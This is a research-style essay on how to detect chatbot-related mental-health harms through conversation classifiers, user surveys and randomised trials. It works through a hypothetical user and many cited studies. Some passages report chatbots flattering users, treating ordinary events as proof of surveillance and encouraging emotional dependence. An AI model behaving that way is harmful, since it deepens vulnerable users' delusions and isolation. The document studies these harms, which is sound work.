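He directs this criticism mainly at the tests developers run on their models. Many of these grade a single reply, and newer ones often stop after five turns, while harmful conversations can run to hundreds. Morrin cites an OpenAI test on suicide and self-harm that used conversations of up to 40 turns. An August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version remained more stable.

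He proposes assessing the whole dialogue as a unit. Researchers would record when a worrying belief first appeared, how the user's certainty changed from turn to turn, whether the chatbot challenged contradictions, and how soon it offered help. They would also ask users how certain they are, how willing they are to consider other evidence, and how they slept that night. With patients' consent, clinicians could link donated transcripts to hospital admissions and other health records.

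The argument also applies to monitoring real users. Moore and colleagues' classifier received each message with only the three before it, while their participants exchanged an average of about 20,000 messages each. Flagging any one message about Dana's colleague would be hard to justify. But in May she asked what a post meant, and in June she said it was about her. A program that compared the two months could detect that she had become certain.

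Nobody has yet shown that such a program would work. A person may become more certain because they have learned something, and a change of tone over two months may be healthy. Longer monitoring also creates more chances for error. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy users each week, and the errors are independent, about 2.6% of them will have at least one false flag after six months.

A company could remove most random errors by requiring several flags over several weeks before acting, but systematic errors would remain. For example, a novelist who spends months writing a paranoid narrator could trigger the classifier every week, and the narrator might become more paranoid with each chapter.

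Moore and colleagues measured how long conversations lasted after particular messages. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average. The researchers can't say whether the romantic messages kept people talking or whether people already attached to the chatbot both talked longer and sent more of them.

### Where flags do best

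Besides covering every user, classifiers don't depend on users' memories. A user may forget by September what she believed in May, but the company can still run a classifier on her messages from May if it has kept them.

Flags also don't depend on users recognizing that something is wrong. In Sharma's study, most users who appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. One group of conversations, much like Dana's, involved supposed surveillance and persecution, and the chatbot treated ordinary social media activity as proof. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so ratings would have made these conversations look better than average.

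The other main advantage of automated flags is speed. A company can respond during the conversation, which a survey or follow-up study cannot do. OpenAI says ChatGPT may encourage users in sensitive moments to contact emergency services, a helpline or someone they trust. OpenAI also notifies parents of safety concerns through its parental controls, and in February 2026 it announced that adults would be able to choose someone for it to notify.

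The accuracy a flag needs depends on the action it triggers. If a flag has a positive predictive value of 39%, showing a helpline number to everyone flagged is easy to defend, because people who don't need it can ignore it. Calling the families of everyone flagged would be much harder to defend, because about six in ten calls would be mistakes.

Flags can also detect a change in the number of cases more reliably than they can measure the number itself. In the example of a million users, suppose the number of real cases doubles from 700 to 1,400 after the company updates its model. The number of flags rises from 1,629 to about 2,259. Roughly 1,000 flags are false in each week, so they cancel out when the company compares the two totals. The company would know that something had changed even if it had only a rough idea of the specificity. A comparison like this might have given OpenAI an early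 warning about its sycophantic update in April 2025, if the company had had a classifier for sycophancy.

This works only if the classifier and the users stay the same. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, especially after May 2025. They could not attribute the rise to any one cause. New Claude models had come out around then, but different people may also have started sending ratings, or users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude.

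### What scanning costs in privacy

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, which makes the logs useful and scanning them intrusive. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. Sarah, a team member, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

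False flags make the intrusion much larger. If the example's classifier ran on 1.2 billion weekly users, it would flag almost two million, about 1.2 million of whom would have no signs of psychosis or mania. Reading all the flagged accounts at five minutes each would take about 4,000 full-time reviewers. A company that only wants to estimate a rate can read a sample instead, but that won't help users outside the sample.

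Scanning could also change what people write. Someone who confides in a chatbot because nobody else will find out may stop if a message could lead to a call to their family. That would deprive them of an outlet and leave the company with no sign that they were in trouble.

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, which has AI models classify conversations and describe them in groups, so that staff can study patterns without reading individual chats. When Anthropic allowed outside organisations to analyse conversations from April and May 2026, its staff reviewed every group description for privacy risks before sharing it. This protects users, but an outsider who receives only group descriptions cannot check whether the classifier labelled any particular conversation correctly. Sharma and colleagues also found that the descriptions were not always faithful to the conversations.

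Moore and colleagues obtained far more detail by asking people to donate their logs, and they removed identifying information before analysing them. But this method limited their sample to 19 people who were willing and able to come forward.

Protecting privacy conflicts most directly with detecting slow harm. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations because privacy restrictions prevented them from following people across conversations. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use rated conversations to study trends. To notice what happened to Dana between January and June, a company would have to keep six months of her conversations, link them to her account, and analyse what she wrote about her break-up, her sleepless nights and her colleague together.

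## What do user surveys catch and miss?

A survey can cover parts of a user's life that never appear in a chat log, such as Dana's lost contact with her friends. Unlike complaints, a survey also has a known denominator, the number of people who answered.

How much a survey reveals about harm depends on what it asks. Most surveys about chatbots ask how people use them, and some ask how people feel about them. Hardly any go through a list of specific harms and ask whether each has happened.

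### How young people use chatbots

In England, 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of them also got help elsewhere (Dolan, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026). Figures are much higher in the US, where nearly one in eight teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to a Pew survey cited in *Science on the Hill* (2026). In a survey of 5,500 US pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also for company or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed (NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026).

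The surveys cover different countries and ages, but their wording also differs. NPR quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He was using a chatbot while anxious, but he might not call that mental health support.

Surveys of use are better at showing change, if the question stays the same. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that the share of young people seeking mental health advice from chatbots rose from about one in eight to about one in five in a year. A regulator can learn from this how many people are exposed, but not how many are harmed.

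### How they feel about them

Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state. More than half used chatbots, and roughly two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child, which would be 8% to 16% of a class of 25. SmarterArticles' blog post *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) relays these results, which Prinstein described to NPR in October 2026. A 2025 survey by Internet Matters, cited in Science News Explores' *5 things to remember when talking to a chatbot*, similarly found that 15% of young people would rather talk to a chatbot than to a real person.

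Preferring a chatbot to people may be a warning sign, but it isn't itself a harm. A bullied child may have good reasons to prefer a chatbot. In a survey described in GeekWire's *What kids tell chatbots but not you*, one in eight child users, and nearly one in four among vulnerable children, said they talked to a chatbot because they had no one else to talk to. Those children might be even lonelier without the chatbot.

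Some questions cannot give a rate at all. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, found that nearly one in five high-school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI, according to NPR's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*. Suppose only 0.5% of students had done so, and each student knew about the love lives of 40 others. The chance of at least one case among 41 people is:

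1 − 0.995^41 = 19%

So a rate of one in 200 could produce the headline figure. News reports can also easily omit that respondents were answering about people they knew as well as themselves. In the same survey, 42% said that they or someone they knew had used AI for companionship, but Newser's *High-School Kids Are Dating AI Now* (2025) reported that 42% had used it that way themselves.

### Asking about specific harms

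The JED survey comes closest to asking about specific harms. It measured well-being, poor mental health, and past suicidal thoughts and attempts separately from AI use, so researchers could compare these with AI use without relying on pupils to judge the cause. Pupils who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and reported more past suicidal thoughts and attempts.

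Kayla Anderson, who leads JED's research, told NPR that the data don't show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether pupils already in distress turn to AI. The comparison is also biased, because only a distressed child can use AI while in distress. A fairer comparison would look at equally distressed pupils and check whether those who turned to a chatbot later did worse than those who turned to a friend or to nobody. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at Prinstein's university, says preliminary data suggest that AI use and poor mental health may each contribute to the other.

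Surveys may also combine different products in one category. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, found that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used "an AI chatbot or companion", a category that covers both Character.AI and ChatGPT. A regulator worried about companion products could not tell from that figure what share of children had used them.

The reported results of these surveys don't show when a problem began, how long it lasted or what it stopped the person from doing. By contrast, the interviewers who asked meditators about 44 items asked about duration and impairment every time.

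### Eleven questions for ChatGPT users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes the largest survey of adult users that a developer has linked to its own records. In November 2024, the researchers offered users a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions and received 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. The other 2,333 came from a random sample of people who used that mode.

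The two groups gave similar answers. Both said ChatGPT had helped them cope with difficult situations. Only a minority in each group considered it a friend or found it more comfortable than talking face to face, though power users were slightly more likely to do so.

Most of the questions are about feelings toward the product. One asks whether users would be upset to lose access for a while, but someone who needs ChatGPT for work could agree without being emotionally dependent on it. Only the last question covers an effect on the rest of the person's life. It asks whether using ChatGPT had decreased or increased their desire to interact with others, but not whether they actually interact more or less. Dana might want to see her friends as much as ever and still turn down every invitation. No question mentions sleep, suicidal thoughts or unusual beliefs.

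The main results are also averages, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). If 1% of users moved from neutral to strong agreement that they would be upset to lose ChatGPT, the average would rise by 0.02. With 2,333 respondents and a typical spread of answers, this change is within the margin of error. Even a direct question about a harm that affects one user in a thousand would find only about four cases among 4,076 people.

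### What the link to conversations adds

OpenAI linked the survey answers to internal account identifiers, so Phang and colleagues could compare the answers of about 400 power users who spoke mostly English with automated labels on their voice conversations. Users who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to it in a larger share of their conversations.

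The classifier for affectionate language had "You're a great friend" among its examples, so the result partly shows only that people who call ChatGPT a friend in a survey also call it one in conversation. That is still useful evidence that they weren't answering the survey at random.

A company could also use such a link to compare people who answered with people who closed the pop-up, check whether heavy night-time users were missing, and look back over the months before the survey.

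Researchers can also use a survey to explain changes that they cannot explain from the logs alone. Phang and colleagues followed power users' conversations for up to three months and found a small group whose conversations became more emotional. They knew too little about these people to tell whether the chatbot or something else in their lives was responsible. They could have used a short questionnaire to ask that group about a bereavement or a lost job.

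Linking has a cost, because users who know that the company can connect their answers to their accounts may admit to less.

### Questionnaires for dependence

For their four-week randomised trial, Phang and colleagues used longer questionnaires that other researchers had developed.

| Questionnaire | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation with ChatGPT, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control, use to change one's mood |
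| Affective Dependence Scale | Longing for and submission to a partner, loss of autonomy, self-deception, negative feelings |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Feelings of loneliness and isolation |
| Lubben Social Network Scale | Contact with family and friends |

Researchers usually validate a questionnaire by checking that answers to its items are correlated, that people score similarly when they retake it, and that scores correlate with those on related questionnaires. Yu, Chen and Yang developed the ChatGPT scale and called their 2024 paper on its validation "a preliminary report". The dependence scale describes a relationship with a human partner, so its validation among couples would not automatically apply to chatbots.

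These checks can show that a questionnaire measures something consistently, but not that a high scorer is being harmed. Clinicians would have to establish that by interviewing high and low scorers, without knowing anyone's score, to find out whether the respondents' work, health or relationships had suffered.

Researchers also disagree about what a high score means. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that these bonds can matter a great deal to people, but conclude that the studies do not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide spectrum of involvement, so there is no obvious cutoff above which a score counts as harm.

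Together, the four questionnaires cover emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people. They leave out delusional beliefs, suicidal crises and the worsening of an existing illness. If OpenAI had given Dana all four in June, her answers would probably have revealed her isolation but not the coded messages.

### Who does not answer, and who answers wrongly

A pop-up survey, like a classifier, misses people who have quit the product. Suppose 200 of 10,000 new users are harmed, and half of those 200 quit, compared with a fifth of everyone else. The true rate of harm is 2%, but the rate among the 7,940 remaining users is 1.3%.

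A pop-up survey undercounts harms that make users leave, but it overcounts dependence. Dependent users are less likely to leave, and because they open the app more often, they are more likely to see the pop-up. A company can avoid both errors by writing to everyone who opened an account in a given month, whether or not they still use it.

People in crisis often don't answer surveys, which makes harm look rarer than it is. Someone in hospital with psychosis is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire from a software company, and a classroom survey misses pupils too unwell to come to school.

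Surveys miss people who don't realise they have been harmed, because they answer no when asked. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot may struggle to recognise when to doubt its replies. If so, the harm itself makes an accurate answer less likely, and the survey undercounts the people most affected.

Memory errors also mostly lower the count. Someone who had two bad weeks in May may not remember them in December. But if the question covers only the past month, people may include something that happened earlier, which raises the count. People's comparisons of the present with the past are especially unreliable. By June, Dana may regard five hours' sleep as normal and report no change.

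### When careless answers outnumber real ones

Careless answers make rare harms look more common. Some people tick boxes at random to reach the end, misread the question, or choose a shocking answer for fun. Suppose 1% of unharmed people wrongly answer yes for such reasons, and everyone who has been harmed correctly answers yes. In a survey of 100,000 people about a harm that affects 0.1% of them:

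100 real cases + 1% of 99,900 others = 100 + 999 = 1,099 people who answer yes

The survey would report a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true one. The same 1% hardly affects a common problem.

| True rate | Rate in the survey | Share of yes answers that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.8% | 96% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 84% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 0% | 1.0% | None |

In practice the problem is probably worse, because the other biases remove real cases. If half of the harmed people never answer, and half of those who answer say no, about 25 real cases remain among roughly 1,000 false ones. The measured rate would then be 1.0%, the same as if the product had harmed nobody.

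Researchers can include a survey item that is almost certainly false, such as a recent trip to Antarctica, and discard the answers of anyone who ticks it. They can also ask about the same harm twice, many questions apart. If 1% of respondents carelessly said yes each time, and the two errors were independent, about 10 people in 100,000 would wrongly say yes both times. But people who tick yes to every question will make both errors, so asking twice removes fewer false reports than this calculation suggests.

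Comparing users with non-users also helps, because careless false answers in the two groups roughly cancel out, but it requires a much larger survey. If the harm occurs only among users and nobody answers carelessly, about 8,000 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 0.1%. If 1% of each group carelessly reported the harm when it hadn't happened to them, the survey would need about 163,000 people in each.

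As with classifier flags, the easiest remedy may be to check a random sample of the positives, in this case by interviewing perhaps 200 of the 1,099 people who said yes.

### An example of a better questionnaire

The questionnaire below follows the order of the meditation interviews. It is illustrative and has not been validated. Every question covers the past three months, and the right-hand column is for a relative or close friend.

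| Have you... | Has he or she... |
|---|---|
| 1. slept at least an hour less than usual on most nights for two weeks? | seemed short of sleep for two weeks or more? |
| 2. turned down people you would normally have seen? | turned down you or others they would normally have seen? |
| 3. tried to cut down on an app or website and failed? | become upset when unable to use an app or website? |
| 4. discovered something important that people close to you refuse to believe? | become certain of something important that you think is untrue? |
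| 5. found out that someone was watching you or sending you hidden messages? | said that someone was watching them or sending them hidden messages? |
| 6. had thoughts of ending your life? | said or done anything that made you fear for their life? |
| 7. stopped a prescribed treatment without telling your doctor? | stopped a prescribed treatment, as far as you know, without telling the doctor? |
| 8. had toothache? | had toothache? |
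| 9. travelled to Antarctica? | travelled to Antarctica? |

Each yes leads to the same follow-up questions:

- **Timing:** When did it begin? Had it ever happened before you started using chatbots?
- **Perceived cause:** What do you think brought it on? (The person answers freely, then sees a list that includes work, a break-up, illness, medication or drugs, and a chatbot.)
- **Distress:** How upsetting was it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely)?
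- **Impairment:** On how many days did it stop you working, studying or looking after yourself or others?
- **Duration:** How long did it last, and is it still going on?

The relative answers the same follow-up questions about the other person, plus two more about how they know what they report and whether they have seen any of the conversations. Every question has a "don't know" option.

Only the follow-up questions mention chatbots, so people who don't use them can answer the same nine items. Questions 4 and 5 describe discoveries instead of symptoms so that someone with a delusion can say yes. Some people who say yes will be right, for example because someone really is stalking them, and only an interview can distinguish them from people with delusions.

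The toothache question is a check on the others. A chatbot is very unlikely to cause toothache, so if users report more of it than non-users, then probably either the two groups differ in some other way or users tend to report more symptoms of any kind.

Dana would say yes to questions 1, 2 and 5. She would blame the break-up for her sleep and her former colleague for the messages. The company could see from her answers to the follow-up questions that a belief about hidden messages began in May, four months after she opened her account, and continues.

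A company that asks question 6 needs someone ready to respond the same day if a user answers yes. It also needs the user's permission before it contacts a relative. The best time to ask the user to name a contact is when the account is new. In January Dana could have named either of two close friends, but by June she was seeing almost nobody.

Even a close relative may know about only some of a person's symptoms. Sophie Rottenberg's mother could have answered yes to the question about sleep, and NPR reports that by Thanksgiving 2024 she had heard her daughter use the word "depression", but she did not know about the suicidal thoughts.

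## What do follow-up studies catch and miss?

If researchers had questioned Dana every month or two from January, they could have recorded her loss of sleep even if she no longer noticed it. They could also have established that her sleep got worse after the break-up and before she began to suspect her former colleague.

Measuring the same people twice shows that they changed, but not why. People often turn to a support chatbot when they feel unusually bad, and many of them would feel better a month later anyway. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma, 2026) tracks users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, through their first four weeks and presents the results as preliminary evidence that such a tool can help people function from day to day. Two of its authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Without a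 group of similar people who did not use Ash, nobody can tell how much of any improvement was ordinary recovery.

To learn whether the chatbot contributed to Dana's insomnia, researchers would likewise need to follow similar people who went through a break-up without a chatbot. Randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not provides this comparison, because if the groups are large, about the same share of people in each will go through a break-up.

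### Nine kinds of chatbot use

The best-known trial of this kind, from MIT and OpenAI, is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It used the questionnaires on loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use described in the previous section. The 981 participants were randomly assigned to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot over four weeks.

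The assigned conditions made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all of them, whichever group they were in.

The first of these results is evidence about the effects of voices and topics, because the trial assigned the engaging voice at random. But participants chose how long to talk, so the second result could mean that heavy use made people lonelier, that people who were getting lonelier talked more, or that something else caused both. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not show which explanation is right. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, would have begun the trial with an ordinary loneliness score, then become lonely and talked to the chatbot at night.

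A trial could test the effect of heavy use by randomising how much participants use the product, for example by capping half of them at ten minutes a day.

The trial also can't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one, because all nine groups used one. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points this out and notes that little research makes that comparison. The participants also sent far fewer messages than the people who donated their logs to Moore and colleagues after a delusional episode, averaging a little over 300 each compared with about 20,000.

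### Replika against word games

A smaller trial did include a group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. They filled in surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, including a 20-item loneliness scale and an 18-item social health scale. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships.

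This is mildly reassuring about large effects, but a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

Guingrich and Graziano also asked whether the daily task had helped or harmed people's social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. They scored the answers once with direction and once by size alone, so that one person's harm would not cancel out another's benefit. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects. But the researchers did not randomise how humanlike people found it, and participants judged the effects themselves.

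The researchers checked on all participants again four weeks after the trial ended. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. Without the comparison group, continued use of Replika might have looked like evidence that companions are addictive.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a trial that assigned students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student chosen at random, or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The chatbot would have looked like a poor remedy for loneliness if the researchers had compared it only with talking to another student, and harmless and useless if they had compared it only with writing in a journal.

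### A chatbot with a dial for warmth

The largest of these trials varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted its behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. The chatbot's manner ranged from cold and formal to friendly, and at the friendly end it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

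In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. A company that tested these chatbots for only a day would have overestimated how much people would like the relationship-seeking ones after a month.

Attachment, by contrast, rose over the month. Each Friday, people rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. This rating rose in all groups, even as people felt less understood, and the relationship-seeking versions raised it by 6 points on average. Most of the rise over the month came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect sadness about that loss more than growing dependence.

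Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency forming. That percentage alone is weak evidence, because about 25% of people would show this pattern if the two trends were unrelated and each went up or down at random. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and for every 11 when the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed personal matters. None of these people had a diagnosis of dependence, and the pattern doesn't show whether their work or friendships suffered.

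The friendlier chatbots had no average effect, good or bad, on standard measures of mood, well-being, loneliness and social contact. People who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who talked about politics.

Whether that counts as harm depends on the comparison. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot once and came back about a month later. People who had spent the month discussing personal matters were no worse off than this group, while those who had discussed politics were better off. The researchers therefore suspect a missed benefit rather than a direct harm. They did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation group, though, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

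The trial also happens to compare passive monitoring with active inquiry. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button, but participants pressed it only for technical problems. At the end, 93% said they had enjoyed the study. Repeatedly asking everyone the same questions revealed the growing sadness, the dependency pattern and the small difference in emotional health, which the button and the satisfaction rating had missed.

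Making the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy itself in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which reports five studies with 3,075 participants. One study followed a representative American sample for three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

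This is consistent with the null results on loneliness. A person can find her friends a little more tiresome in the first month without feeling lonely, because she has the chatbot. If she then sees them less, she may become lonely later. *Optimising for Flourishing* makes the related argument that loneliness scales can miss a slow loss of social skills and relationships.

### A year of ordinary use

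Only a much longer study can show whether that happens. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, about four months apart. They asked about social uses of chatbots, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, 26% to 30% of people reported such use.

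People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more in the next. People whose chatbot use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but the reverse link was not significant.

Dunn thinks the broader measure reflects a stable part of how people see themselves and would change slowly. That is plausible, but emotional isolation was measured with a single question, and single-question measures are noisy. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

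The order of events also doesn't prove that one caused the other. A depression that develops over eight months could make someone talk to a chatbot in the spring and feel isolated in the summer, even if the chatbot did not contribute to the isolation. Folk and Dunn asked about break-ups, moves and other major events to rule out some alternative causes, but researchers can adjust only for the causes they ask about.

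Another approach is to use existing records to reconstruct how people were doing before they used the product. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses large amounts of social media data gathered over time to estimate the long-term effects of companion chatbots. This saves years of waiting, but the data cover only people who post, and only what they choose to post.

### What trials of mental health tools record

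Makers of mental health chatbots run trials, and some of the results are good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, found benefits from Flourish, a well-being app for students. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a promising trial of Therabot, which researchers built to simulate cognitive behavioural therapy. The trial enrolled 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. The researchers gave 106 of them access for eight weeks, with daily prompts for the first four.

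A trial designed to show a benefit can easily miss harms. When the Flourish researchers asked what using the app had been like, 58% of participants volunteered that their well-being had improved. Meditation research suggests that an open question like this would elicit far fewer reports of harm than a checklist.

*How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (Munir, Dallison and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of self-help apps, websites and similar tools for young people, published between 2019 and 2024. Twelve studies described how they had looked for adverse events, and eight reported adverse events in their results. The review's table of studies shows that these two groups overlap little.

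| | Reported adverse events in the results | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Described how they looked for them | 4 | 8 |
| Did not describe it | 4 | 21 |

Only four of the 37 studies both described how they looked for harms and reported what they found, and three of those four tested versions of the same app, Spark. Another eight described how they looked but did not report what they found. The 21 that did neither include studies of XiaoE, an AI chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, and Stressbot, which sends exercises as messages.

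Three studies implied that nothing had gone wrong but did not explain how they would have detected a problem. One of them, a study of a mindfulness e-book, stated that "there have been no reported adverse effects among those using mindfulness interventions". This was false, since Shapiro had already reported such effects in 1992, and it does not cover what happened to the 31 people who read the e-book. Munir and colleagues classify this study somewhat inconsistently, because their table also counts it among the 12 that described an assessment.

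Ten studies used questionnaires on mood or well-being, five asked about suicidal thoughts or other risks, and two relied on participants to come forward. In one of these last two, a randomised trial in Kenyan schools, the researchers used passive monitoring, telling students that they could talk to the staff if they felt distressed. In a trial of Spark, by contrast, participants and their guardians filled in a symptom questionnaire every week. That trial recorded four adverse events among young people who used Spark and two in the comparison group. With 160 participants, chance could easily explain the difference, but readers can compare the two groups.

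A reported rate can rest on few answers. In a trial of an online anxiety programme with 536 participants, four of the 80 people who answered (5%) said their anxiety had got worse.

Munir and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may have monitored harm without reporting it, and they warn against applying their percentages to the wider literature. They suggest that researchers may assume self-help tools are low-risk, or worry that questions about harm will discourage participants. They recommend combining a checklist with open questions, and point out that a questionnaire researchers already use can detect deterioration with almost no extra work.

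### Harms that begin after the last questionnaire

Most of these trials lasted three or four weeks, too short to catch what happened to Dana. Surveys in January, May and September, as in Folk and Dunn's study, would have detected the lost sleep and the missing friends in May. With added questions about unusual beliefs, the September survey would have recorded her certainty about the messages, some three months after it formed.

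How much a short trial misses depends on how long a harm takes to develop. Suppose that, among people who will eventually suffer a harm, it begins six months after first use on average, and that those who haven't yet suffered it have the same chance of it beginning each week.

| Length of follow-up | Share of cases that have begun |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 11% |
| 4 weeks | 14% |
| 8 weeks | 26% |
| 12 months | 86% |

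A four-week trial would miss six cases out of seven, even if nobody dropped out and everyone answered perfectly. If the harm builds up slowly, as Dana's did, fewer cases would begin in the first weeks and the trial would miss even more.

The six months are invented because the real delays are poorly known. One hint comes from Aquilina's report, in which a 13-year-old girl had exchanged thousands of messages over the three months before her mania. Accounts from the Human Line Project date many harms to particular months of 2025, but calculating a delay also requires the date of first use. For an assistant product, even that date is ambiguous. If a man used ChatGPT for spreadsheets for two years and then began to confide in it, the delay should probably be counted from when he began confiding.

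A company could find the second date in its records and ask new confiders the same questions after one, three, six and twelve months. The first year of answers would show how long trials need to be.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Some harms begin when use stops. In February 2023, Replika's maker stopped its AI companions from doing erotic roleplay, and some users described the change as losing a partner. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back for paying users after protests, and later retired it. The person who told the FTC about shaking and being unable to eat was reacting to the August withdrawal.

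Most of what we know about such losses comes from people who posted or complained about them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study by Laestadius and colleagues of accounts of emotional dependence on Replika. Users reported intense feelings of loss and emotional harm when the company abruptly altered or ended the relationship. The study appeared before the change of February 2023, so it describes earlier disruptions. It used grounded theory, which builds categories from what people say. This method is good for learning what a loss is like, but it can't show how many users felt it, how they had been before or how long it lasted.

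Kirk and colleagues followed people from the start of a trial until their last day of access to a chatbot. On that day, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. People who had talked with it for a month were twice as likely to do so as those who had had one conversation, so politeness alone doesn't explain the goodbyes, although the two groups were not randomised. Those who said goodbye also reported much more sadness than those who didn't, 66 points against 36. But the last questionnaires came on the last day of access, so the trial ended just as any withdrawal effects would have begun.

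A planned retirement is an unusually good opportunity to study how users feel after losing a model. When users quit on their own, their reason for quitting may also explain how they feel afterwards, but a retirement takes the model away from everyone on the same day, whatever state they are in. The company could survey users before the announcement and again after a week, a month and six months, then compare them with equally heavy users of a model that remained available. It could also keep the old model running for an extra month for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, as a comparison group.

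The later surveys matter because the first week may make the harm look greater or smaller than it turns out to be. A user who grieves for a week and then starts seeing friends again may be better off by the sixth month, while another may seem fine until they next have a bad night.

### Who leaves, and who never joins

Participants drop out of long studies. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one of Folk and Dunn's four surveys, 979 (46%) answered all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). If the people who became most isolated were the most likely to stop answering, the study underestimates the link between chatbot use and isolation.

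Short, well-paid trials lose fewer participants, but even a small loss can matter when the harm is rare. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation in Kirk's month-long trial, 1,820 finished and 176 did not. Suppose that 1% of those who finished and 10% of those who left had come to serious harm. That would be about 18 people in each group, so the results would miss about half of the cases. Dropout was about equal in all the randomised groups, which is reassuring, but people can leave two groups at the same rate for different reasons. Telephoning the 176 would have been a cheap way to find out why they left.

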